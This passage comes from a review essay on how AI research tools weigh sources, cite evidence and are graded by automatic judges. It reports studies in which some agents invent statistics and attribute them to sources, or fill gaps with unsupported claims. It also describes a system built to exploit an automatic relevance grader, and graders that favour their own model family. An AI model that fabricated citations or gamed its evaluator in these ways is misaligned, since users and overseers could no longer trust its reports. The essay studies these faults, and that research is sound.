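| Record plus weighting principle | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

For the two larger models, restating the facts had a clear effect, and the weighting principle had a much larger one. Arranging the facts in a record made little further difference. It is also hard to argue that the two models had a good reason to ignore the track records, such as an assumption that binders rarely move, because repeating facts they already had should not have changed that assumption.

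The weighting principle is a general version of the decision rule that Frederickson asks for. The researchers wrote it once, without knowing the answer to any scenario, and it changed how two models handled hundreds of scenarios. People can therefore add some of their judgement to a pipeline through a well-written prompt. But somebody still has to choose the principle, and this one lists what to consider without specifying what to do when a reliable source has poor evidence.

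The method doesn't work for every model. The weighting principle barely changed how the smallest model responded to track records, although it made the model more sensitive to independent evidence. In a separate test, Qwen3.8-27B still scored 0 when the scenarios included the exact counts of correct reports. The researchers did not try these changes on any of the commercial models.

### Retracted papers

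A retraction is one of the clearest warnings about a source. A model that looks up whether a journal has retracted a paper is verifying a fact, which should be easier than weighing two conflicting reports.

Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, collected 217 papers that had received a lot of attention online. Of these, 173 had been retracted, and the others had corrections or other concerns. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini each title and abstract 30 times and asked it to rate the quality of the research. None of its 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 190 of the papers received fairly high scores.

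The researchers also took 61 claims from the retracted papers and asked the model ten times whether each was true. It answered positively about two-thirds of the time. The researchers left out papers retracted only for duplicate publication or ethical violations, because those reasons don't make a finding false. Some of the 61 claims may still be true, since a retraction removes the support for a claim but doesn't prove it false.

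The quality ratings did not show whether the model lacked information about the retractions or failed to use it. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, therefore asked three open-weight models directly about 161 of these papers, all retracted before October 2023. The models had no web access. GPT OSS 120B identified 18% of the retractions, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 12%. The models often gave the wrong reason even for the retractions they identified.

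Using several models would not have helped much. All three missed the same 125 papers, whereas about 98 would have been expected if their answers had been independent. A team that accepted a warning from any of the three would have caught 36 retractions, seven more than GPT OSS found alone.

When the models read unretracted papers from a large set, they wrongly claimed a retraction in only about 0.1% of their usable answers. But some of these claims cited an invented retraction notice, with a journal and volume number, which could easily mislead a reader who didn't look it up.

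Thelwall also asked the models whether the papers in this set contained "clear errors" in their methods. Gemma 3 flagged such errors in at least 97% of the papers from every journal, so its warnings can't help a reviewer decide which papers to distrust. GPT OSS flagged them in 58–95%, depending on the journal. In a small manual check, some of the flags were wrong and others pointed to trivial errors, such as a missing decimal point.

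Online products do better, but not reliably. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025. They asked each tool for an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and asked whether the paper had been retracted and why.

ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for 8 of the 15 papers. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which are made for researchers, did not do so for any paper. The scoring was strict. A tool that called a paper "heavily criticized" without mentioning the retraction got no credit. With only 15 papers, small differences between tools mean little, but a score of 0 for all three specialised products is hard to attribute to chance.

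For evidence synthesis, the first two questions matter most, because a user who wants an overview won't think to ask about each paper's status. Microsoft Copilot included the retracted paper without a warning in 2 of 15 cases, and SciSpace did so in 8. A low figure may not mean that a tool recognised the retraction, since it could have failed to find the paper.

Researchers often overlook retractions too. Thelwall and colleagues cite studies which found that people still cite retracted papers, mostly favourably. In Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*, Thelwall says that ChatGPT "does not seem to be designed to be aware of" retracted information.

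Checking for retractions would not be difficult, because the Retraction Watch database is available to download and ordinary software could compare every paper in a pipeline with it. A person or a model would then have to judge only what each retraction means for the review. A paper retracted for fabricated data should be excluded, but one retracted because its authors published it twice may contain good results.

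### From invented sources to real ones

Invented sources make these experiments easy to interpret, because a model can't have learned anything about them. But people rely heavily on what they know about particular sources when judging them. Schuster and colleagues mention a 1951 study in which American participants found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. A general ranking that puts newspapers above individuals would wrongly put *Pravda* first. It would also be a poor guide when a government has an interest in the answer.

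It's unclear whether a model that follows the general ranking for invented sources would do the same for real ones. It may have learned that one newspaper is careful and another isn't, and that knowledge could correct the ranking or add new biases. The experiments used invented sources to exclude such knowledge, so they can't show how accurate it is.

Track records are also much easier to use in these scenarios than in real life. Zhang and colleagues tell the model how each source performed in eight checked cases. A reviewer has no such figures for a drug trial's investigators or a health website, and has to piece the record together and decide whether the earlier work is similar enough to be relevant. GPT-6 Sol's score of 100 shows that it can use a track record when given one, which is only the last step of this work. A model that ignores a clearly stated record seems unlikely to do better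 when it has to find one.

Real sources also differ in several ways at once. A large, well-reported trial may be paid for by the manufacturer, while the only independent trial is small and old. By design, the swap test avoids such trade-offs because it varies only the track records. The test of independence is closer to real conditions because it varies track record, evidence quality and independence together, but it allows only two options for each and two possible answers.

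### Would people do better?

Nobody has given these tests to people, so there is no human score to compare with 0, 33 or 100. People would not necessarily score near 100. In the experiments that Schuster and colleagues cite, people rated a statement as more accurate if they had heard it just once before, and this effect could outweigh the credibility of the source. Psychologists have also found that the order of evidence affects people's conclusions, as it affected Qwen3.5-27B's.

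A fair comparison would give experienced reviewers and members of the public the same scenarios as the models. It should include the restated facts and the weighting principle, because people, like the models, may know which source is better but not use that knowledge. Each person should see only one version of a scenario, since anyone who saw both would notice the swap. The researchers could then compare how much individuals vary with how much the models vary.

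### One claim about very different models

In the swap test, some models ignored the track records and others followed them almost every time. A paragraph of advice moved two models from giving the records almost no weight to mostly following them. These results are hard to reconcile with a common objection to automated evidence synthesis, that machines lack contextual judgement, if it is meant as a claim about all models. Any limits these models have in weighing sources differ between models, and not all are fixed.

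But the variation means that if a company replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-6 Sol in its pipeline, the same two conflicting sources could produce the opposite conclusion, with nothing in the report to explain why. When a human review team changes how it weighs evidence, it can amend its protocol, and readers can see the amendment. A developer could do something similar by publishing the weighting principle in its prompts and rerunning a swap test whenever it changes the model.

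## Human testers and automatic graders in building research tools

Developers of research tools often change the prompts or replace the model, and after each change they need to know whether the reports have improved. Reading hundreds of long reports would take people weeks, so developers use models to grade them. Anthropic's June 2025 account of its research tool describes the model grader and a fault that human testers noticed.

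The engineers began with about 20 questions that resembled real use. Early changes to the prompts had large effects, and a rise in the success rate from 30% to 80% is easy to see with 20 questions. A rise from 80% to 85% would be a single question, so later improvements need a larger test. The grader let the engineers score hundreds of reports on five criteria:

- factual accuracy, meaning whether the claims match the sources;
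- citation accuracy, meaning whether the cited sources match the claims;
- completeness;
- source quality, meaning whether the tool used primary sources over lower-quality secondary ones;
- tool efficiency, meaning whether it used the right tools a reasonable number of times.

Anthropic tried using several graders for the separate criteria but found that a single model call, which returned scores from 0 to 1 and a pass or fail, was the most consistent and the closest to human judgements. The company gives no figure for the agreement. The grader worked especially well on questions with a clear answer, such as which drug companies have the three largest research budgets, where marking is verification in Frederickson's sense.

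Human testers noticed that early agents kept choosing content farms over academic PDFs and personal blogs that were more authoritative but ranked lower in search results. Content farms are websites that mass-produce pages to rank highly in search engines. The engineers added rules about source quality to the agents' prompts, which helped.

### Why a score for source quality could miss this

Anthropic doesn't explain why its automatic evaluation missed the problem, or say whether the grader was already scoring source quality when the testers noticed it. The explanations below are therefore inferences.

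The criterion favoured primary sources over secondary ones, which may have been the wrong distinction. A specialist's blog and a content farm can both be secondary sources, so a grader that applied the criterion literally might have scored them the same.

The grader may also have lacked the information it needed. If it was given only the report and the cited pages, it couldn't detect that a better paper was further down the search results, but a tester who knew the subject or repeated the search could. Testers who read many reports could also notice the same kind of website turning up repeatedly, which a grader can't do if it scores each report separately.

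Averaging could have hidden a low score. A report that scores 0.9 on four criteria and 0.4 on source quality averages 0.8, only 0.1 lower than if it had scored 0.9 on all five.

Finally, the grader may have shared the agents' preferences, particularly if it was also a Claude model. For example, it could have given too much weight to apparent relevance, as the older models in Wan and colleagues' study did.

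A developer could test some of these explanations by replacing the good sources in a report with content farms that make the same claims. If the source-quality score fell, the grader can detect poor sources, and the next thing to check would be the averaging or the input the grader normally receives. If the score stayed the same, the criterion or the grader would need to change.

A single developer's account is enough to establish that this fault occurred and that people found it, but not how often testers find such faults, how many they miss, or how much the new rules improved the sources. Anthropic also reports no comparison of testers and the grader on the same reports. The admission about content farms is probably more reliable than the claim that the grader matched human judgements, because a company has little reason to invent a fault in its own product. Newer graders might well catch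 content farms, especially with a criterion that mentions them, but somebody had to notice the problem before anyone could write that criterion.

### Checking a grader against people

Developers usually validate an automatic grader by having people score some of the same outputs. According to *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), they then calculate accuracy, a correlation or Cohen's kappa. A grader can do well on average on any of these measures and still have a serious weakness.

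An early example comes from Microsoft's search engine Bing, whose researchers had GPT-4 judge whether documents were relevant to a query. *Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences* (2023) compares one version of the prompt with human assessors on 3,000 pairs of queries and documents. The percentages it reports imply roughly these numbers:

| | Model: relevant | Model: not relevant |
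|---|---|---|
| People: relevant | 1,580 | 420 |
| People: not relevant | 100 | 900 |

The model agreed with people on 83% of the pairs, and 94% of the documents it called relevant were relevant. But it rejected 21% of the documents that people considered relevant. Rare faults are even harder to see in an agreement rate. If 2 in 100 reports rely on a retracted trial and the grader misses all of them, its agreement with people falls by at most two percentage points.

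Scores for different criteria may not be independent either. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) reports that graders often confuse one quality with another, such as fluency with relevance, so a well-written report might get a better score for its sources than it deserves. *LLJ Cards* (2026) argues that a score that is valid for one use isn't necessarily valid for another. By this reasoning, a grader that reliably marks lists of drug companies still needs a separate test before anyone uses it to judge sources.

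Shared errors limit the benefit of adding graders, as they do in screening. For ten models used as graders, Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. If n equally good graders have errors with correlation ρ, their average is about as precise as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent graders. Ten graders with a correlation of 0.21 are therefore worth about 3.5. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only if the analysis ignored the shared errors.

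A different type of automatic grader may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster graders. The two types agreed with each other more than with human labels, and the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model. Some of these may not be real errors, because the human raters may have followed unwritten conventions. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) found that models marking graduate students' English also agreed with each other more than with people.

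Graders can also favour text from their own family of models, a bias that *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) calls "LLM narcissism". Shared errors can produce this effect even if the grader has no stylistic preference. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark those of other models. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company or family, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated models more accurate than itself.

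Suppose a grader would answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. A weaker tool gets 60 right, and the grader agrees with 57 of those answers and with 12 of the tool's 40 mistakes, for a score of 69. A stronger tool gets 90 right, and the grader agrees with 75 of those and with 3 of its 10 mistakes, for a score of 78. The real gap between the tools is 30 points, but the gap between their scores is 9.

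### Gemini grades Gemini

*DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared nine research tools from the second half of 2025 on 100 tasks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the criteria for each task, set their weights and scored the reports out of 10. Google's tool, built on the same model, came first with 8.51, and Anthropic's came second with 7.53.

The researchers recognised the risk of self-preference, so they also had OpenAI's GPT-5 score the reports. GPT-5 gave lower scores but also put Google's tool first, with 5.29 against 4.73 for Anthropic's. Seven of the nine tools kept their positions, and the other two swapped places. OpenAI's tool came third both times, so GPT-5 didn't rank its own company's product any higher.

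Google's lead was 30% of the gap between the best and worst tools with Gemini as the grader, and 22% with GPT-5. This is good evidence that Gemini's self-preference can't fully explain the result, although it may explain part of the lead. However, GPT-5 appears to have used the criteria that Gemini had written. If those criteria favour the kind of report that Gemini tends to write, changing the grader wouldn't remove the advantage. Gemini gave the same ranking in three separate runs, which shows that it was consistent but is little evidence that it was right.

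Seven experts with doctorates reviewed the tasks in Wang and colleagues' test, and at least four of them approved 80% of those that had passed the automatic filters. Four experts also labelled 80 factual statements, and a separate automatic fact-checker agreed with them on 73%. An expert working with GPT-5.2 then re-examined 20 of the disagreements and sided with the fact-checker in 70% of them. The recheck did not cover statements on which the experts and the fact-checker had agreed. The validation also included no human ratings of overall report quality, the measure on which Google's tool led.

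"Quality" also had a narrow meaning. The general criteria were coverage, insight, following instructions and clarity. The researchers deliberately left factual accuracy to the fact-checker, and no general criterion covered the choice of sources. Manus, a general-purpose agent, came eighth for quality but first for facts, with 82% of its statements confirmed. Anthropic's tool came second for quality and eighth for facts, with 61%. The two rankings agreed on the order of 19 of the 36 possible pairs of tools and disagreed on 17, about what chance would produce, so a tool's quality score was almost no guide to its accuracy.

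### The dispute over relevance assessors

Researchers who study search engines have better data on replacing people with automatic graders. Much of it comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run every year since 1991. Teams submit search systems, and human assessors decide which of the documents the systems find are relevant to each question. Their decisions become the answer key for scoring the systems. Soboroff (2024) says in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* that the assessment usually takes six contractors two to four weeks.

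*UMBRELA* (2024) presents an open-source copy of Bing's grading method, which uses GPT-4o. Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, tested it on 77 sets of search results from 19 teams. Assessors and UMBRELA each graded passages for the same 27 questions, and the researchers ranked the systems once with each set of grades. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau,

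τ = (C − D) / (C + D),

where C is the number of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order, and D is the number that they put in opposite orders. For the quality and fact rankings in *DeepResearchEval*, τ is (19 − 17) / 36 = 0.06. For UMBRELA and the assessors it was 0.89, which means that they disagreed about the order of roughly one pair in 18. The researchers concluded that UMBRELA could replace human assessors for ranking systems.

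On individual questions, however, the average τ was only 0.55. Many of the differences cancelled out over 27 questions. This is reassuring for someone comparing search engines, but less so for someone who needs the sources for a single question judged well.

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, objected that the high overall τ came partly from poor systems, which any method can tell apart from good ones. Among the 20 best systems, τ fell to 0.51, so UMBRELA and the assessors disagreed about which system was better in nearly a quarter of the pairs. Researchers who claim to have improved on the best existing system need the top systems to be ranked correctly.

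The same drop might have occurred between two people, because the best systems were close together and there were only 27 questions. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that having no second assessor left out an important comparison. Soboroff cites a 1998 study by Ellen Voorhees in which people's disagreements about relevance did not affect the order of systems at TREC, but that doesn't show how well two people would agree on these 20.

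Clarke and Dietz's other evidence is harder to dismiss. They entered a system designed to exploit automatic grading. It pooled documents from 15 preliminary searches, had GPT-4o judge them, and ranked them by those judgements. The system came 5th under UMBRELA but 28th under human assessment.

They also simulated every team using UMBRELA to reorder its results. The systems improved by the assessors' grades, so UMBRELA is useful inside a search engine, but it could no longer measure the systems properly. Twelve of them scored above 0.95 out of 1 under UMBRELA but only 0.68 to 0.72 under the assessors' grades. Among the top five, UMBRELA's ranking reversed the assessors' order for seven of the ten pairs (τ = −0.40).

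Soboroff objects more generally that no system can score better than the answer key, because any departure from the key counts as a mistake. Suppose ten documents are relevant to a question, and a model's key lists eight of them and two irrelevant ones. A perfect system that returns the ten relevant documents scores 80%, while a system that uses the same model and repeats its mistakes scores 100%. Kim and colleagues' graders show the same effect, since they underrated models more accurate than themselves.

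The ceiling is a reason not to use a model's key to measure systems that contain the same model or a better one. It gives no reason to think that people judge relevance better than models do, because the argument applies to human keys too, as Soboroff accepts. Soboroff allows an exception for a model with extra information, such as human judgements on the same questions. He also suggests that models could look for assessors' mistakes.

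The assessors did make some mistakes. For a question about cancer rates on the "east coast", one assessor gave the top grade to a document about people of Eastern European heritage, which UMBRELA had rejected. In another case, UMBRELA identified the Roman general Marius from a list of clues that never named him, but the assessor marked the document as irrelevant. When they disagreed, though, UMBRELA was more often the lenient one.

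Upadhyay and colleagues also tested two ways of combining people with the model. In one, the assessors graded only passages that UMBRELA had not rejected, which cut their reading by about 40%. In the other, they also saw UMBRELA's grades. Neither brought the ranking of systems noticeably closer to the ranking produced by fully manual grading, and the researchers concluded that the human work had no obvious benefit.

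The support for that conclusion is limited because each arrangement used different questions, and assessors couldn't restore relevant passages they never saw. Average agreement with UMBRELA on individual questions was 0.55 when people worked independently, 0.62 when UMBRELA had filtered the passages, and 0.72 when they saw its grades. The different questions may account for some of the increase, but agreement would also rise if assessors tended to accept the grades they were shown.

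Soboroff is a co-author of the UMBRELA study, which appeared two months after his objection. The two sides disagree more about what the data justify than about the data themselves. Clarke and Dietz point out that *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023), which they helped to write, had already reported a τ of 0.86 with GPT-3.5 and still warned against abandoning human assessment. A high correlation on today's systems supports using a grader for quick comparisons of those systems, but it can't show that the grader will still work after developers have built it into their products.

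*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers kept human assessors to judge relevance the following year and added a task inviting teams to submit automatic judgements. TREC assessors had traditionally invented the questions they judged, and so knew what would answer them. In the 2025 track, software instead turned groups of related search queries into long questions, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models divided these into sub-questions, which people reviewed and edited.

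The 2025 assessors graded a passage mainly by counting how many sub-questions it answered. This makes grading more consistent by turning much of the judgement into verification, but it leaves out the quality of the source. One of the organisers' examples of a relevant passage contains an advertisement for a company that sells help with student essays. UMBRELA's 2024 prompt did include an instruction to consider how trustworthy each passage was.

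*LLMs as Assessors* (2026) describes a possible compromise, in which the model's confidence is estimated and people review only the doubtful cases. This would save a lot of reading but miss confident errors, including those that several types of grader share, so people would still need to check a random sample of the confident decisions.

### What outsiders can check

Independent researchers could look for faults that a developer's tests missed, but they need access to more than the finished report. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined what the developers of 24 working systems had disclosed. Most of these systems carry out computing research, such as designing and running experiments, rather than evidence synthesis.

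| What developers disclosed | Systems |
|---|---|
| Code | 20 (83%) |
| Prompts | 17 (71%) |
| How they selected the reported result | 16 (67%) |
| Random seeds or execution traces | 9 (38%) |
| Any method for checking that results were new | 9 (38%) |

A random seed lets someone repeat the same random choices, and an execution trace records what the system did at each step. At least 11 of the systems came with code but had neither a seed nor a trace. Knowing how developers selected a result also matters, because a system that makes ten attempts and reports the one its grader scored highest will look better than it usually performs.

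One person did most of the coding for the survey. A second coder, working only from abstracts, agreed on 90% of a sample for released materials but on only 50–60% for more interpretive questions. The figures for code, seeds and traces are therefore among the more dependable. Ding and colleagues did not test whether the released code runs, so the share of systems an outsider could repeat may be lower still.

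Developers can also stop validating a grader when they update a system. Komissarov and Ustyuzhanin (2026), in *AI-Research Agents in the Wild*, examined 139 public software projects related to AI research agents. Of these, 33 used a language model to decide whether to accept the output, 48 used ordinary code, and 19 used both. The other 39 had no such check, though the collection includes libraries and benchmarks that may not need one. One project, The AI Scientist, runs experiments and writes papers about them. Its developers released a test that compared its grader's scores with human ratings of 500 conference papers, but dropped the test from the next version.

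For a research tool that searches the web, a trace would be more useful than a seed. Web pages change and companies replace their models, so even the same random choices may not reproduce a report. A trace could show which searches the tool ran, which pages it found and which it passed over, and an outsider could use it to check for a preference for content farms. When users complained that agents were missing obvious information, even Anthropic's own engineers couldn't tell whether the cause was a bad search, a poor choice of source or a failed tool until they traced every step.

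## Audits of the sources and citations in research tools' reports

Outsiders rarely have traces like the ones Anthropic's engineers used, so most audits start from the finished report. The auditor splits the report into statements, matches each statement to its citations, opens the cited pages and decides whether they support it. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) audited nine commercial answer engines and research tools this way, mostly with a model in place of a human auditor.

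The method fills in two grids, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source that the report lists. In the citation grid, a tick means that the statement cites the source. In the support grid, a tick means that the source supports the statement, whether or not the report cites it there. If C is the number of ticks in the citation grid, S the number in the support grid, and B the number of cells with a tick in both, then

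citation accuracy = B / C, and citation thoroughness = B / S.

Citation accuracy is the share of citations whose source supports the statement. Citation thoroughness is the share of possible correct citations that the report includes. Three further measures count the listed sources that the report never cites, the relevant statements that no listed source supports, and the listed sources needed to support every statement that can be supported. The last three measures assess whether the text's statements are relevant to the question, whether the text gives only one side of a debate, and whether it does so with great confidence.

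### Four accurate citations to one press release

Suppose a research tool's report contains four claims about a new drug: it lowered blood pressure by 10 mmHg, the effect lasted twelve weeks, side effects were mild, and patients need only one pill a day. The report cites a different news article for each claim, but all four articles are rewrites of the manufacturer's press release, and each contains all four claims.

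The citation grid has 4 ticks and the support grid has 16. Citation accuracy is 4/4, or 100%, and every statement has support. Citation thoroughness is only 4/16, or 25%. The tool could raise it to 100% by citing all four articles after every statement, which would make the report look even better supported without adding any evidence.

The repetition does affect one of DeepTRACE's measures. A single article would support all four statements, so only 25% of the sources are necessary. But four independent trials that each supported all four statements would produce the same grids and score, because the grids record whether a source supports a statement, but not where the source got its information. An auditor would have to trace each article to its origin, and would then count one source instead of four.

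### What DeepTRACE found

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues asked each product 303 questions. Of these, 168 came from a website that presents both sides of public debates, and experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology contributed the rest. The results are as of 27 August 2025, so the tools tested are more than a year old. The table gives results for five research tools and, in the last row, for GPT-5's ordinary web search.

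| Tool | One-sided answers | Relevant statements with no support | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 54.7% | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| You.com deep research | 63.1% | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity deep research | 63.1% | 97.5% | 58.0% |
| Gemini deep research | 80.1% | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5 web search | 69.7% | 58.9% | 31.4% |

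Even the best score, 79.1% accuracy for GPT-5's research tool, leaves many errors. A report from the tool had about 142 statements with 1.4 citations each, so about 41 of its roughly 198 citations would be inaccurate. OpenAI's web search did much worse, which suggests that the pipeline around a model matters as well as the model.

Some of the figures may be wrong. Gemini's citation accuracy is 50.3% in the paper's table but 40.3% in the text. GPT-5's research tool scores exactly 87.5% on three measures, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. The Perplexity figures are also hard to reconcile. An average report had 30 statements, about 7 of which counted as relevant, and almost none of those 7 had support. Yet the report also had about 6 citations, and 3 or 4 of them were accurate. Most of the accurate citations must therefore have belonged to statements marked irrelevant, a label intended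 for greetings and introductions. Many statements were probably mislabelled, so the 97.5% figure is doubtful.

GPT-5 did the scoring, which included about 80,000 decisions on whether a source supports a statement. On 100 such decisions, its answers correlated with people's at 0.62. Grading errors can make the gap between good and bad tools look smaller than it is, as happened with Kim and colleagues' graders. Self-preference is a less likely problem, since GPT-5 gave one OpenAI product the best citation score and another the worst.

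One-sidedness is harder to interpret. An answer counted as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement for each side. Many of the questions, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", invited a one-sided answer. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues show that GPT-5's research tool could argue for either side of a debate, depending on which way the question leaned. That is a serious fault in evidence synthesis, where the conclusion shouldn't depend on what the user seems to believe. But the measure doesn't show whether an answer weighs the evidence well. It passes a report that gives the opposing view one dismissive sentence and fails one that correctly concludes that nearly all the evidence points one way.

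Nobody ran the same audit on reports written by people, so it is unknown whether 79% is worse than a careful analyst would score.

### Tracing a bad citation to its origin

DeepTRACE can detect a bad citation but not explain it. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (August 2026), Hirsch, Wan and colleagues had access to full traces from MS-Agent, TrajectoryKit and Nvidia's AI-Q, which were the top three open-source systems on a leading benchmark for research tools.

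In all three systems, searchers condense web pages, researchers turn the results into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. MS-Agent also has a reporter that writes the chapters. Information can change each time one agent passes it to the next. Hirsch and colleagues take a sentence from the final report that its citations don't support, and compare it with what the agent that wrote it had received. If the sentence matches those inputs and carries the right citations, they go back to the agent that supplied the inputs and repeat the test. An agent can make four kinds of mistake:

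- it writes something that its inputs don't support (a hallucination);
- it relies on input that had no citation;
- it uses cited input but drops the citations;
- it keeps some of the citations but not all those the sentence needs.

The researchers measured citation recall, the share of sentences needing a citation that have at least one supporting citation. A sentence that needs a citation but has none lowers recall but doesn't affect citation accuracy.

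| System | Citation recall | Errors traced to the orchestrator | Errors that were hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | about 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | about 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

TrajectoryKit often invented a precise statistic and attributed it to a source that didn't contain it. Hirsch and colleagues think the most likely reason is that it runs on a much smaller model than the orchestrators of the other two systems, though they didn't test the same system with different models. Its reports still scored about as well as MS-Agent's for general quality, so someone grading general quality would have missed the problem. Some of MS-Agent's errors were more mundane, such as citing the ID numbers of its own internal notes instead of the web pages those notes were based on.

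The orchestrator's share of the blame is probably too high, because the trace starts at the final report and stops at the first agent found to have made a mistake. If the researcher agent invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops the citation, only the orchestrator is blamed. When Hirsch and colleagues tested AI-Q's agents separately, the researcher made mistakes in 70.8% of its sampled sentences and the orchestrator in 30.9%.

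In the separate tests of these systems, mistakes were much more common when agents combined sources than when they condensed one document at a time. For single documents, the error rate was 3.8% for the snippets that AI-Q's searcher copied out and 0.9% for MS-Agent's summaries. When AI-Q's searcher summarised all the pages from a search together, it made mistakes in 62.0% of sentences.

The researchers then tried two simple changes to AI-Q on 50 tasks. One gave the orchestrator the original snippets in place of the researcher's notes, and the other told it not to use information without a citation. Recall rose from 64.5% to about 70% with either change, but the standard errors are around 4 points, so some or all of that gain could be chance. Citation precision, which is close to what DeepTRACE calls citation accuracy, rose from 87.6% to 94.1% with the snippets and to 91.0% with the instruction.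 Most of AI-Q's citations were good even before the changes. Its main weakness was sentences without needed citations, which a reader would miss by checking only the links in a report.

A small OpenAI model, GPT-5 mini, did the scoring. On 50 sentences from AI-Q, its labels matched the human annotators' final decisions 76% of the time (κ = 0.62). The annotators agreed with each other slightly more (κ = 0.71). This comparison validates the grader, but the study has no human-written reports to compare with those of the three systems.

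### Sources that contradict each other

An agent can pass all of these tests and still handle its evidence badly, for example by reporting one source faithfully and ignoring another that disagrees. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) looks for such failures in the traces of two open frameworks, each run on 100 research tasks. Open Deep Research used GPT-5, and Step Deep Research used Step-3.5-Flash.

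| Problem found in the run | Open Deep Research | Step Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored a contradiction or relied too heavily on one source | 10 | 23 |
| Filled gaps with claims that the evidence didn't support | 25 | 80 |
| Drifted away from the user's instructions | 51 | 7 |
| None of these | 44 | 13 |

A run could have several problems, so the columns add up to more than 100. Neglected contradictions were less common than invented content, but their frequency may understate how often frameworks miss conflicting evidence, because a framework's trace contains no contradiction if it never finds the study that disagrees.

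Yu and colleagues also tested agents that search for a single fact. On one set of 100 questions, an agent using GPT-5 mini stopped searching too early in 75 runs. Only 19 runs were free of errors, yet 41 gave the right answer, so at least 22 right answers came from runs with errors. Auditors who checked only the final answers would have marked those answers correct.

People read a sample of traces to work out the categories of error, and GPT-5 then applied them. One of the frameworks it graded ran on GPT-5 itself. There was no human baseline, and people might also disagree about where rightly trusting the best source becomes relying too heavily on it.

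### Papers the report never mentions

All these audits start with what a tool found or wrote. A tool that correctly cites every study it finds has a citation accuracy of 100%, even if it finds only a fifth of the important studies.

In *TaxoBench*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) gave seven research tools the topics of 72 highly cited surveys of research on language models and counted how many of the surveys' 3,815 cited papers the tools found. The best tool, which used OpenAI's o3, found 20.9%, or about 11 of the 53 papers in an average survey. Google's Gemini found 15.2%, and four of the tools found less than 7%. The o3 tool is old, but three newer agents tested later found at most 25.1%, and they improved mainly by listing more papers.

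The tools probably missed less of the important work than this implies. The surveys' reference lists served as the answer key, so a good paper that the experts had left out counted as a mistake, as did a relevant paper published after the survey. Another team of experts would also choose a somewhat different list, and the researchers didn't measure how different. As in Sollini and colleagues' test of chatbots, the human score for finding papers is 100% by definition. However, the tools had an unusual advantage in 119 of 504 runs, because they found the survey whose references they were supposed to reproduce.

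TaxoBench tests organisation separately by giving models the experts' papers and asking them to arrange the papers into a tree of categories. The models tested in this part were from mid-2026 and included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. For a human baseline, two people built trees from the same papers, but only for 10 of the 72 surveys.

The comparison depends heavily on the measure. The researchers compared how two trees group the papers by checking, for every pair of papers, whether both trees put the pair together or both kept it apart. The score is corrected for chance, so 100% means identical groups and 0% means agreement no better than random. Models scored 35.8% against the experts, while the two people scored 22.9% against each other, so there is no sign that models group papers less well than people do.

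On a measure that compares the chain of category names above each paper, people scored 53.9% and models 28.2%. But a tree with no organisation scores 27.5%, so the measure barely separates one model from another. The measure also depends more on the category names than on where the papers are placed. When the researchers kept the experts' categories but placed the papers at random, the result still scored 77.3%.

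The difference in depth is clearer. Expert trees averaged 4.86 levels, and the two people's trees averaged 4.60 and 4.70 on their ten surveys, but no model averaged more than 3.97. When told to add levels, GPT-5 reached the experts' depth, but its agreement with their groups fell from 29.0% to 14.7%, and two-thirds of its lowest-level categories contained a single paper. People found more layers of meaningful distinctions in the same literature than the models did, although a shallow tree isn't necessarily wrong.

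### Scoring 1,517 references

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked nine chatbots and answer engines 30 questions each in the first week of July 2025 and collected 1,517 references. They scored the references using CRAAP, a checklist for evaluating sources that covers currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose. One of the two researchers rated every reference from 1 to 4 on each criterion, and they settled the final scores together. With only two raters who discussed their answers, the study can't show how far other people would agree. It also had no human baseline, such as the references a librarian would have chosen for the same questions.

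ChatGPT and Claude had the highest average totals, 15.48 out of 20, and Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS had the lowest, 11.65. These products ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are long out of date. The separate criteria are more informative than the totals:

| System | Relevance | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Medium 3 | 3.48 (second of nine) | 2.36 (lowest) |
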